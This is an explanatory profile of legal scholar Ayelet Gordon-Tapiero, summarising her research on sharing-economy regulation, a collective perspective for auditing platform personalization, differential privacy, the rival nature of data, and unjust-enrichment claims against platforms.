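# Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero: career and writing on data, platforms and generative AI

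## Legal training and the move to computer science

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero is an Israeli legal scholar who writes about online platforms, privacy and generative AI. She trained as a lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is now a research fellow at its Rachel and Selim Benin School of Computer Science and Engineering. She is also a research fellow and academic manager at the Just Lab, a Hebrew University group that studies unjust enrichment, the legal doctrine under which a person who gains unjustly at another's expense must give up the gain.

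Much of Gordon-Tapiero's writing since 2022 concerns the harm that personalization can do and the profits that platforms make from it. In her work, a platform is an online company that collects and acts on data about people, such as a social network or a search engine. It personalizes by choosing what to show each user based on what it knows or infers about them. More recently, she has written about the companies that build generative AI.

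She publishes as Gordon-Tapiero, but Hebrew University pages also list her as Ayelet Tapiero and Ayelet Tapiro-Gordon, and Georgetown University lists her as Ayelet Gordon.

### From international law to consumer protection

Her first degree was a BA in law, cum laude, according to her Hebrew University law faculty profile, *Ayelet Tapiro-Gordon*. Her early interest seems to have been public international law. She represented the faculty at the international rounds in Washington of the Philip C. Jessup competition, in which students argue an invented dispute between states before a mock International Court of Justice. She also won the Fritz Overlander Award for outstanding students in the field. Later she worked as a research assistant to Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University, on matters connected with his seat on the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that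 monitors how states comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Shany sat on the Committee from 2013 to 2020, so her work for him probably falls in those years, though the profile has no date for it or for the degree.

Gordon-Tapiero also spent some time in practice, interning in litigation with Yaacov Weinroth, a prominent Israeli trial lawyer, and then advising an industrial company. In *Interview with Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero*, an undated conversation on the website of the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center, she recalled the company job as a mixture of tax, labor law, real estate, corporate law and professional standards. She felt she knew a little about many areas and wanted to learn a lot about one, so she went back to the law faculty. She has been a research fellow there since 2016 and also advised students on the international master's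 programs.

She chose the field of consumer protection. Her doctoral dissertation, *Regulating the Sharing Economy*, deals with markets in which people sell each other the use of things they own but do not fully use, such as a spare room through Airbnb or a seat in a car through Uber. Eyal Zamir, who works on contract law and the psychology of legal decisions, supervised it.

Consumer protection law traditionally covers deals between a business and a private individual, so it does not directly apply when one private person rents a room to another, although the guest may face much the same risks as in a hotel. In the interview, Gordon-Tapiero gave everyday examples. A hotel has to pass a fire inspection before it opens, but a grandmother who rents out her home for two weekends a year does not. Some ride-sharing platforms do not require the driving history or periodic car checks that taxi drivers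 had to provide. A toy bought from a stranger online may not meet the minimum safety standards that apply to toys sold in shops.

Extending the old rules would interfere with the contract between host and guest. The dissertation examines whether regulators should interfere with such contracts at all, what tools they should use, and how far interference fits with theories of contract. Gordon-Tapiero argues that no single rule suits every market. Fire safety, for example, matters for lodging but hardly at all for Upwork, where people hire freelancers, or for the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. She proposes several regulatory tools and wants regulators to examine the dangers of each market separately before choosing among them. This approach requires a lot of work from regulators, who have to study each new kind of platform as it appears.

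The other part of the thesis concerns ratings and reviews. Strangers get into each other's cars largely because earlier passengers have left good ratings. Gordon-Tapiero identified behavioral biases that make such ratings less reliable than they look. Users who don't know about these biases will underestimate the risk and may enter transactions they would otherwise have avoided. She thought that understanding the biases could help people overcome them and improve the rating systems. Redesigning the systems seems more promising than warning users, since psychologists have often found that a warning about a bias does little to remove it.

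The year of her doctorate is uncertain. She was still writing her dissertation at the time of the interview, and her faculty profile lists its title and supervisor but not the date of the award. She held a postdoctoral fellowship at Georgetown in 2022–2023, which suggests she had finished by 2022.

### Among computer scientists

Her move toward computer science began before she finished her thesis. In the interview she said that she had recently joined the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center as a research fellow to take part in its Data Co-ops Project. She belonged to the center's Cyber Law Program, a group that mixed law and computer science. The center lists among the program's people Shany, her former employer, and David Hay, the director, who is a computer scientist at the Benin School. The start date of her fellowship is not public.

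A data cooperative is an organization through which people jointly decide how data about them is used. The problem it should solve, as Gordon-Tapiero described it, is that companies earn large profits from information about their users, while the users know little about what the companies collect, have no control over it and receive no money for it. She worried about the effects on democracy as well as on people's finances. A cooperative would be a new intermediary between users and platforms. A person who dislikes a platform's terms can only accept them or leave, but a cooperative with many members might be able to bargain.

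At that point the cooperative was still a plan. To work, it would have to solve computer science problems, such as how to analyze members' data without exposing any one of them. It would also have to settle legal questions, including what it owes its members, whether they can withdraw data it has already shared, and what happens when they disagree. Gordon-Tapiero could help with these because she had spent years working on contracts between strangers on platforms and on when regulators should intervene in them. She also drew a connection between her dissertation and the project, since both concern what a community can do for its individual members.

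In this work she regularly collaborated with two computer scientists, Katrina Ligett and Kobbi Nissim. Ligett, a professor at the Hebrew University, studies data privacy and the fairness of algorithms. Nissim, a professor at Georgetown, introduced differential privacy in 2006 with three other researchers. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, and analysts usually meet it by adding random noise to the result. Ligett co-wrote Gordon-Tapiero's 2022 paper on a "collective perspective" on personalization, and both Ligett and Nissim wrote with her on data as a rival good, one that is worth less to others once someone has used it.

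Gordon-Tapiero then moved to Georgetown University, where Nissim worked. The university's *Fritz Family Fellowship* page lists her as a postdoctoral fellow for 2022–2023, and her Lawfare author page confirms that she held the fellowship at Georgetown's Initiative on Tech & Society. Faculty from at least two parts of the campus design and mentor each fellowship project, which suited someone working between two disciplines. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that academic year, in November 2022. Her first long article on generative AI, *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), written with Kaplan, dates from the fellowship, according to its author footnote. The footnote gives her current post as postdoctoral research fellow at the Benin School.

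The Benin School post has no public start date either. An undated biography by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation with an office in Israel, lists it alongside the Federmann fellowship. Her author note in *Unreal and Unjust*, published in October 2025, lists the same two posts. By then she called herself a "Fellow", and in 2026 a "Research fellow". The change in wording may or may not reflect a new appointment.

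Her profile at the lab, Just Lab's *Dr. Ayelet Gordon Tapiero*, justifies working this way on the grounds that a legal response to a technology has to rest on a real understanding of it. In their article on AI training, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan divide the making of a generative model into collecting a dataset, training the model on it and releasing the model to users. They argue that copyright scholars have concentrated on the first and last stages and neglected the training. Their legal proposal depends on this technical division, which they took in part from work by scholars who know the engineering.

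### Yotam Kaplan and the Just Lab

Her main co-author on the legal side is Yotam Kaplan, who holds the Frieda & Solomon Rosenzweig chair at the Hebrew University's law school and is a visiting professor at Washington University in St. Louis, according to WashU Law's *Yotam Kaplan*. Kaplan earned a doctorate at Harvard, clerked for then-Chief Justice Dorit Beinisch of Israel's Supreme Court, and practiced commercial law before becoming an academic. Kaplan specializes in remedies, meaning what a court can order once it has found a wrong.

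Kaplan leads the Just Lab, which is funded largely by a European Research Council Starting Grant. Bar-Ilan University put the grant at 1.2 million euros when it announced the award. The grant is meant to revive unjust enrichment, an old and rather neglected part of private law, and apply it to problems that affect whole societies. Hebrew University's *Prof. Yotam Kaplan* page lists the climate crisis, the opioid epidemic and the development of AI. The publications and drafts on Just Lab's *Research* page follow that program fairly closely. Kaplan, Maytal Gilboa and Roee Sarel published an article on climate change as unjust enrichment in 2024, and Kaplan, Gilboa and Ohad Somech are writing one on opioids. Another member, Shay Hay, applies the doctrine to family matters such as paternity fraud and the refusal of a religious divorce, while Gordon-Tapiero applies it to platforms and AI.

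Just Lab's *Team* page lists her as Research Fellow and Academic Manager but does not give a starting date or describe the manager's duties. It also still lists her as a postdoctoral fellow at the Benin School.

The footnotes to her articles show how closely the two groups overlap. She wrote *Deepfake Liability* (2026) with Kaplan and Parchomovsky, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They thank Ligett and Nissim for comments and acknowledge Kaplan's European grant, the Fritz fellowship, a gift to Georgetown's public policy school and a joint AI research hub of the Hebrew University and the Technical University of Munich. Kaplan's grant also supported *Unreal and Unjust*, which Gordon-Tapiero wrote alone. The journal printed the wrong grant number for that article, and she corrected it in a corrigendum (Gordon-Tapiero, 2025). The Just Lab reports that her co-written article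 on AI training won first place in an international competition for legal scholarship on AI and liability, run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington.

No source from 2026 indicates a newer post. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues gave her affiliation as the Benin School in March 2026. Steigman (2026) gave the same affiliation in May, in *Addictive by Design?*, a notice for the Hebrew University's British supporters.

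Steigman discussed an article on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship and emotional support, in which Gordon-Tapiero returned to consumer protection. She wants courts to treat such software as a product, so that users it harms can sue the developer for defective design or failure to warn. In an interview with the technology site TechRadar, she cited *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an American case in which the court had accepted that a companion app could be a product. The ruling is a useful but limited precedent, because it came from a federal trial court at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts. She also ranked education above litigation and regulation as a way to change what companies build. She had shown similar trust in informed users in her writing on Airbnb ratings.

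### Main publications

The dates below come mostly from the research portal of the Hebrew University and, for the 2022 paper, from the CSAuthors bibliography *Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero*.

- 2022: *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective*, with Alexandra Wood and Katrina Ligett, Symposium on Computer Science and Law
- April 2024: *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, with Yotam Kaplan, *George Washington Law Review*
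- March 2025: *On the Rival Nature of Data*, with Katrina Ligett and Kobbi Nissim, Symposium on Computer Science and Law
- 2025: *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, with Yotam Kaplan, *Ohio State Law Journal*
- October 2025: *Unreal and Unjust*, *Journal of Tort Law*
- March 2026: *Deepfake Liability*, with Yotam Kaplan and Gideon Parchomovsky, *North Carolina Law Review*
- Forthcoming as of May 2026: *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, *George Washington Journal of Law and Technology*

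## Work with computer scientists on personalization and data, 2021 to 2025

*The Collective Aspect of ‘Incoming Vector’ Personalization*, a Federmann Cyber Security Center blog post from about 2021, presents an early public version of Gordon-Tapiero's argument about personalization. The post came out of the Data Co-ops Project. Its example is an invented user named Jane, who searches YouTube for healthy quiche recipes, joins a Facebook group on healthy living and posts pictures of salads on Instagram. Soon she sees ads for healthy food and invitations to similar groups, which she may well like. But she may also miss a job ad because the platform inferred something about her and showed the ad to other people instead. She could not tell this from her own feed, because she would have to compare it with other people's.

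Gordon-Tapiero worked out the argument with Ligett and Alexandra Wood, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. They presented a short version, *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective* (2022), at a symposium in Washington and published the full article in a Vanderbilt University law journal in 2023. In it, the three argue that most attempts to regulate personalization will fail because they treat both data and harm as individual matters.

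### Two flows of data

The outgoing vector, a term the blog post credits to Ligett, is the flow of data from users to platforms. It includes what people like, search for and write to each other, as well as data from outside the platform. Facebook can record a visit to any page with a "like" button, even if the visitor never clicks it. Platforms have also obtained data on people's location, shopping, credit scores and voter registration. The incoming vector is the flow of content from platforms to users: posts, ads, notifications, suggested groups and friends, and the order in which they appear.

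The two flows form a loop, because a platform uses outgoing data to choose what a person sees, and the person's reaction becomes new outgoing data. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deal mostly with the outgoing vector, meaning what a company may collect and for what purpose. Discrimination, manipulation and disinformation reach people through the incoming vector.

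A person can't stop the loop by withholding information about herself, because platforms also learn about her from other people. The authors call this the collective nature of data. They borrow a classification from Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, who distinguished between inferences based on people's ties to one another, their similarities and their differences.

Social ties are the simplest case. Alice uploads a party photo that includes Bob, or she installs Facebook's Messenger app and shares her contact list, which includes Bob's number. If enough of Bob's friends do this, Facebook can map his social circle even though he never joined.

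Platforms can draw inferences from similarity even when the two people have no connection. For example, they can infer gender by finding patterns in the photos, likes and language of users who stated their gender and applying those patterns to users who did not. Platforms can also use difference, by learning how most people behave and then picking out someone who departs from the pattern.

A small number of volunteers is enough for such inferences. The article mentions a study that linked low agreeableness, a personality trait, to compulsive buying. Anyone who knows that result and a stranger's agreeableness score can guess the stranger's shopping habits, even if the stranger took no part in the study. The authors draw here on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual rights over data cannot address effects on whole populations.

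### Why the usual remedies fall short

Consent fails partly for the familiar reasons that people don't read terms of service and couldn't negotiate them if they did. By one estimate in the article, if all users read every privacy policy they agreed to in a year, the lost working time would be worth $781 billion.

But even careful readers would not be safe. A US bill called the DETOUR Act would let Alice refuse to take part in a platform's behavioral experiments. If Bob agrees to take part, Alice may still see what he came across during an experiment. Another US bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, would let users switch to a feed without personalization. If Alice switched, her feed would still consist largely of things her friends had found through their personalized ones.

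The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to offer the option of recommendations without profiling. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, advises in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should not nudge people toward the profiled option and should stop collecting data to profile anyone who has turned it off. This cuts off some of the data flowing from Alice, but it does not affect what Bob passes on to her.

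Public archives of ads have a different gap. The Honest Ads Act, a US bill that followed Russian interference in the 2016 election, would make platforms publish political ads with a description of the audience the advertiser targeted, but not of the people who saw them. These groups can differ a lot because the platform's algorithm also decides who sees an ad. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied ads for science and technology jobs and found that fewer women than men saw them, although the advertiser intended the ads to be neutral. Women are a more expensive audience, so an algorithm that merely saves money could produce this result. An archive of targeting criteria would list such an ad as aimed at everyone.

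Ad archives also leave out ordinary posts, and much of the disinformation before the 2016 election was not in ads. Twitter acknowledged that about 1.4 million of its users had been exposed to content from nearly 4,000 accounts controlled by Russia's Internet Research Agency.

Under self-regulation, outsiders depend on what companies choose to report. When the European Commission reviewed the first year of its 2018 code of practice on disinformation, it found that third parties lacked the data to evaluate the problem independently.

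Some engineers want people to keep their data in personal stores and decide which apps can read it, as in the Solid project. This gives users more control over collection, but platforms can still make inferences from other people's data, and nobody learns what platforms show to whom. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues rated Mozilla Rally more highly. Firefox users who joined Rally volunteered facts about themselves and records of their browsing for research. Rally covered both vectors, but without a formal privacy guarantee.

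These arguments show that individual controls are incomplete, but they can still help because someone who turns off profiling may be harder to manipulate. The case that such controls are not enough is much stronger for discrimination, because no setting on Jane's phone could reveal the job ad she missed.

### What a collective perspective would have to show

The authors propose giving a third party what they call a collective perspective, a view that only platforms have now. It would have to cover many people, because if one white person saw a housing ad and one Black person did not, that would not prove discrimination.

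It would also have to link both vectors. A record of what appeared on people's screens, without their age, race or location, cannot reveal how the platform decided who saw what. It would have to run continuously, since algorithms change and some harms, such as a drift toward more extreme content, only appear over time. The authors would also like it to distinguish facts users supplied from facts the platform inferred, so that a law could allow personalization based on supplied facts and forbid it based on inferred ones.

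How many people are enough depends on the size of the gap. Take an invented example, which is not in the article. A housing ad reaches 5% of one group and 4% of another. In a sample of 2,000 people per group, that means 100 viewers against 80. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.05 − 0.04) / √(0.045 × 0.955 × 2/2,000) ≈ 1.5

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so the sample is only weak evidence of a real difference. With 10,000 people per group, and 500 viewers in one and 400 in the other, z rises to about 3.4, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. An auditor could then be confident that the gap is real, but not that the platform caused it. The advertiser's targeting may be responsible, or one group may spend more time online. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect useful samples to range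 from dozens of people to hundreds of thousands, with larger samples needed for small groups and subtle effects.

They rule out platforms as the only holders of this view, because platforms profit from the content they would be checking. They are open to a government agency, a nonprofit, a closely regulated company or a data cooperative doing the work. Researchers with approved projects, journalists, or agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission could query the data. One reason not to rely on agencies alone is that they look for violations of existing law, while a researcher or journalist may notice a harm that no law covers yet.

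Legislation would have to create or designate the body, require platforms to cooperate and specify who may ask questions. It could also protect users who install software that records what they see, a practice that platforms' terms of service restrict. The body should face strict limits on sharing data. Agencies could use its findings to enforce anti-discrimination and consumer law. Gordon-Tapiero's next article was about court claims against platforms.

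### Protecting the people in the data

A database linking people's race, religion and health to everything they see online would itself be dangerous. The authors respond that the body often needs only totals, which it can compute without holding individual records.

One of their tools is differential privacy. A procedure satisfies it if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about that person. In the local version, each person's device adds noise to the data before sending it, so the collector never holds the original data.

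An old survey trick, applied to the invented housing example, has each phone flip a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether the ad appeared, and on tails it flips again and reports yes or no at random. A single yes then means very little, but the analyst knows that about a quarter of all phones will report yes because of the coin alone, and can correct for this. However, the added noise makes a difference between groups harder to detect. Rates of 5% and 4% become reported rates of 27.5% and 27%, and with 10,000 people per group z falls from 3.4 to about 0.8. Restoring z to 3.4 would take about 184,000 people per group. A larger ε would reduce that number, but there may still be too few people to detect subtle discrimination against a small minority.

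Secure multiparty computation can avoid much of this distortion. Several organizations share a calculation so that none of them sees the underlying data. A phone could split its answer into random-looking numbers that add up to the answer and send one to each organization. Each organization adds up the numbers it receives, and its sum is meaningless until combined with the others. The organizations could then add noise once, to the total, which would barely distort a count of several hundred. The data stay private unless enough of the organizations collude.

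Neither technique protects people from what others can learn from the totals. Differential privacy hides what Bob contributed, but someone can still apply a pattern found in other people's data to him, which is the problem the article began with. The rules about who may ask which questions therefore matter a great deal.

The authors say little about who would enforce those rules against the monitoring body. They want legislation to restrict it, and they warn that it might use privacy as an excuse for doing too little. But the industry might also capture it, or a government might ask it which groups respond best to political messages. Splitting the computation among several organizations spreads access to the data but doesn't settle who chooses the questions. Publishing every query and adding outside audits would help, but the authors do not develop either idea in detail.

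### Platforms and the EU's researcher-access rules

Platforms seem unlikely to cooperate voluntarily. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give the example of three New York University academics studying political ads. Facebook closed their accounts in August 2021, saying that their automated data collection put users' privacy at risk. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. These cases support Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues' view that the law has to compel platforms to cooperate. Even then, a platform could hand over incomplete data without outsiders noticing, so collecting some data directly from users would help as a check.

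The DSA comes closest to a real test. Its strictest rules cover services that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month, and fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that platforms do not publish.

Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors criticized the DSA for separating ads from data about the people who saw them, but they relied on the Commission's 2020 proposal. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) go much further. Researchers may request data covering both vectors, such as profile information, histories of what individual users saw, and the data that platforms use to personalize recommendations.

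Researchers apply for access for a specific project on risks to the EU, and their access ends on a set date, so the rules do not provide a continuous view. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide and can take longer in justified cases. The Irish regulator's guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, requires requests to be necessary, proportionate and limited in scope.

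Researchers also have to specify the data they want, often without knowing what a platform holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff" that the new rules did not resolve. According to Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, the law also doesn't define "data", and platforms tend to take the word to mean aggregated, anonymized datasets that they define in advance. Aggregates could be enough for a collective perspective if they showed what each group of people saw. But when platforms choose the aggregates in advance, they also largely determine which questions researchers can study.

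As of September 16, 2026, more than ten months after the rules took effect, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The rules allow something like a temporary collective perspective in principle, but had not yet produced one.

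Regulators may get platform data sooner than researchers. The Commission and the national regulator responsible for a platform can demand data themselves, as Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission notes in *Technical conditions and procedures*, though only to check compliance with the Act.

### Data as a rival good

In *On the Rival Nature of Data*, presented at a symposium in Munich in March 2025, Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and Nissim (2025) argued that data is a rival good, meaning that one company's use of a dataset does not leave it intact for the next. They developed the argument the following year with Muhammad Saad of Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy. Economists mostly consider data non-rival, and plans for research access usually assume that many people can study the same data.

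In the 2026 version of *On the Rival Nature of Data Use in the Context of Privacy*, Gordon-Tapiero, Saad and colleagues distinguish data from its use. Anyone can copy a file without loss, but each answer from a sensitive dataset reveals a little about the people in it, and these privacy losses add up. Two answers that are harmless separately can expose someone when combined. For example, if a company published its total payroll before and after one employee left, anyone could subtract to find that employee's salary. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Nissim had proved much more generally that enough sufficiently accurate answers allow an attacker to reconstruct almost an entire database.

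Differential privacy assigns a number to the privacy loss from each query. If one query has a loss of ε₁ and another has a loss of ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose a dataset has a total privacy budget of 1. Its keeper could answer one counting question with a typical error of about one person, or divide the budget equally among ten questions with a typical error of about ten people each. Any budget one analyst uses is no longer available to the others, so the use of data is rival in this sense.

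In *Navigating the Data Use & Privacy Tradeoff*, Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and colleagues (2026) propose data curators who would track and allocate a shared privacy budget across all users. They recommend that regulators favor analyses that use little of this budget, accept less accurate answers where possible, and encourage synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. If the generating method has a formal privacy guarantee, people can reuse the synthetic records without further privacy loss. The researchers say US regulation recognizes that privacy harms accumulate but still assesses each dataset separately when it is released. They also find that EU and US law relies too heavily on individual control.

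The 2026 argument rests on accumulating privacy loss. Reusing a dataset also weakens statistical validity, because testing more hypotheses on it produces more false findings by chance. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The 2023 article made the related point that an auditor with more questions needs more observations. An argument from validity would apply more widely than one from privacy, since it covers data about the weather as well as data about people, but the 2026 version does not use it.

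An economist could reply that the scarcity comes from the privacy rule, not the data, since a company that ignores the budget can keep querying as much as it likes. The authors more or less allow for this by limiting their claim to privacy-sensitive uses and asking regulators to treat those as rival. The practical difficulty of tracking use seems more serious. A shared budget works only if someone can track every use, but platforms and data brokers hold many overlapping copies of data about the same people. Synthetic data helps only with questions its makers anticipated.

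The budget would also constrain a collective perspective. A body that monitored personalization continuously would ask about the same people repeatedly, and each answer would reduce their privacy. It would have to ask fewer questions, accept noisier answers or keep recruiting new people. Someone would also have to decide whether to use the remaining budget for a journalist's question about job ads or a regulator's question about an election.

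## The proposal to take platforms' profits from harmful algorithms, 2024

In *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (April 2024), Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan proposed that courts take away platforms' profits from harmful personalization. A monitoring body of the kind Gordon-Tapiero proposed with Ligett and Wood could reveal such personalization but would not make it less profitable.

### From mistaken payments to wrongful profits

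Suppose someone sends money to the wrong bank account. The recipient has broken no promise and done nothing careless, so contract and tort law give the sender little help. Under the law of unjust enrichment, the recipient must give the money back. But a recipient who honestly took the money for a family gift and spent it on an expensive vacation may have a defense against repaying all of it. The doctrine also covers a hospital that saves an unconscious patient. The patient usually owes the fair market price of the treatment, despite never having agreed to pay.

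The recipient and the patient did nothing wrong, so they have to give back only what they received or its value. If the recipient had honestly invested the money and made a profit, he could usually keep it. Courts treat wrongdoers more harshly. The article's main example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather Francis, who had left Elmer most of his estate and might have changed the will. No New York statute stopped a murderer from inheriting, but the state's highest court refused to let Elmer benefit from the crime and gave his share to Francis's two daughters.

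Disgorgement is a remedy that takes a wrongdoer's profits, even when they exceed the victim's loss, mainly to deter wrongdoing. In a hypothetical case, a harmful ranking system earns a platform $10 million more than a safer one would, but victims can prove only $2 million of harm. Damages would leave the platform with $8 million of the extra profit, while disgorgement would take all of it. However, disgorgement deters fully only if the platform always loses in court. If the platform expects to lose half the time, it can still expect to keep $5 million on average.

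Disgorgement is mostly for wrongdoers, so the proposal depends on whether ranking posts can be a wrong when no statute forbids it. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan say the standard is high but that courts have always been free to recognize new kinds of injustice, as in *Riggs*. The analogy is imperfect because Palmer had committed murder, and the gap in the law concerned only the inheritance. A platform that promotes false but lawful posts may not have broken any law.

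### Why harmful content pays

Social networks earn most of their money from ads. The longer people stay and the more active they are, the more ads they see and the more the platform learns about them. To show how this business model affects what people see, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan rely mostly on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021.

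In 2017 people spent as much time on Facebook as before, but they watched more videos and made fewer posts and comments. Executives worried that these passive users would eventually leave. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interaction", or MSI. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare five, and a comment thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points by a measure of closeness, 0.5 for close friends and 0.3 for strangers.

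In an invented example, one post gets 100 likes from close friends and scores 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50. Another starts a fight among strangers, who leave ten comments, and scores 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90. The second post ranks higher, although only a tenth as many people reacted to it and all of them may have been angry.

In a 2018 memo, Facebook staff asked whether the company rewarded outrage and reported that posts with negative comments got more clicks. Facebook nevertheless moved to "downstream MSI", which ranked posts by how much engagement the company predicted they would generate. A post could now rank higher because it resembled earlier posts that had started fights. The Civic Integrity Team, which worked against hate speech and disinformation, warned that the new metric promoted false and divisive content. Facebook adopted some of the team's fixes, but only in certain countries, because it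 feared losing engagement and income.

The documents are good evidence that Facebook knew about the problem and weighed it against revenue, but they contain far less information about how much of its profit came from harmful content. The article's claim that an alarming share came from fake news rests on a 2016 *Forbes* column. The authors also assume that other platforms work in much the same way.

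### What counts as unjust profit

The proposal covers profits from illegal discrimination, from exploiting vulnerable users and from promoting socially harmful content.

Discrimination is the easiest case legally because US law already bans it in ads for jobs and housing. An advertiser can exclude a group directly, use a stand-in such as zip code, or ask the platform to find people similar to those on a biased list. But ads can reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser is neutral. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought Facebook job ads with identical target audiences. The audience reached was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 90% male for lumber job ads.

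Basileal Imana and colleagues (2021) compared ads for similar jobs at different companies, so that differences in qualifications could not explain any gender skew. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan cite the study as showing skew on both Facebook and LinkedIn, but Imana and colleagues found it only on Facebook.

It is less clear that the platform is the wrongdoer. The article cites a 2019 decision by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but the commission found that employers had broken the law by excluding women and older workers from their Facebook ads. The federal government did later sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing ads. Meta settled in 2022 and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing statute. A penalty that small does not deter a company with more than $100 billion a year in advertising revenue, but disgorgement could.

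The main examples of vulnerable users are children and teenagers. TikTok's algorithm promotes videos with trending hashtags, including videos of dangerous dares such as the "blackout challenge", in which children have died. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan point out that TikTok has removed hashtags or added warnings once a trend attracted enough bad publicity, so it could presumably have acted earlier.

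The people harmed also include victims of human trafficking. Facebook had known since at least 2018 that traffickers used its services, but it acted only when Apple threatened to remove its apps from the App Store. A company report found that Facebook had sold more than $150,000 worth of ads that facilitated trafficking. This is an unusually exact measure of unjust profit, but it has little to do with personalization, since the ads would have been just as wrong if Facebook had shown them to everyone.

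Socially harmful content is the hardest category to define. A shorter article on the legal website Lawfare, also titled *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2023), uses the nine weeks between the 2020 US presidential election and the attack on the Capitol as an example. Before the election, a Facebook task force had removed hundreds of groups with violent or hateful content. Afterward the company lifted many safeguards, and on December 2 it split up the Civic Integrity Team. Hundreds of thousands of posts then attacked the legitimacy of the election, while moderators removed much less than before.

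In the Lawfare article, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that the resulting profits are unjust because Facebook chose an algorithm it knew promoted false and dangerous content, removed existing safeguards, and took a great risk that ended in serious harm. They think these reasons are sufficient even if nobody can prove that Facebook caused the attack. They expect courts to ask how the news feed affected the visibility of Donald Trump's posts, a question Facebook had refused to answer for its own Oversight Board.

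Dropping the causation requirement makes such a claim much easier to bring, but it also removes a limit on liability. Many companies take risks with public safety, and courts would need a way to decide which of them must give up their profits.

### Whether personalization causes polarization

The 2024 article treats personalization as a cause of polarization. A year earlier, Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett had said it was uncertain whether personalization was increasing or reducing polarization. The evidence that appeared in between does not explain the change.

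In the largest experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) followed more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 election, giving some a chronological feed and leaving the others with the usual ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content, but their political attitudes did not become measurably more or less polarized. Such an experiment could miss slow effects, as well as effects on society as a whole, because everyone else still had the usual feed. Facebook's emergency election measures, in force for part of that time, may also have made the usual feed less harmful than normal.

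Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found an effect from a narrower change. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that raised or lowered the ranking of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. After ten days, those who saw fewer such posts in their feeds felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

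The two results are compatible because a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the 2020 experiment, it also showed people more political and untrustworthy content. Ranking can probably make people more hostile, but nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the polarization in American politics, so the article should have made a weaker claim.

### How the claims would work

For the authors, the main advantage of unjust enrichment is that gains are easier to measure than harms. Damage to trust in elections, for example, is spread over millions of people, and no single victim could prove a share of it. The profit is a sum of money that belongs to one company, and a court can order that company to hand over its records.

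Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan also prefer a flexible standard to a fixed rule. If a regulator banned downstream MSI, a platform could switch to a slightly different metric with the same effect. Under a standard, a court could look at the result and take the profit whatever the metric was called. But platforms would not know in advance which profits they could keep, and finding out might take years of possibly conflicting rulings. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept this drawback and advise patience.

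Users could bring class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group and receives a somewhat larger share of the award. State attorneys general could also sue, as about forty did when they brought unjust enrichment claims against tobacco companies, and perhaps nonprofits could too. Having several kinds of plaintiff makes it harder for an industry to block enforcement by influencing one agency. Dividing the money among users would often be pointless, however. Facebook had more than 240 million users in the United States in 2022, so the hypothetical $10 million would come to about four cents each. Under the proposal, courts could instead direct money to causes such as online safety.

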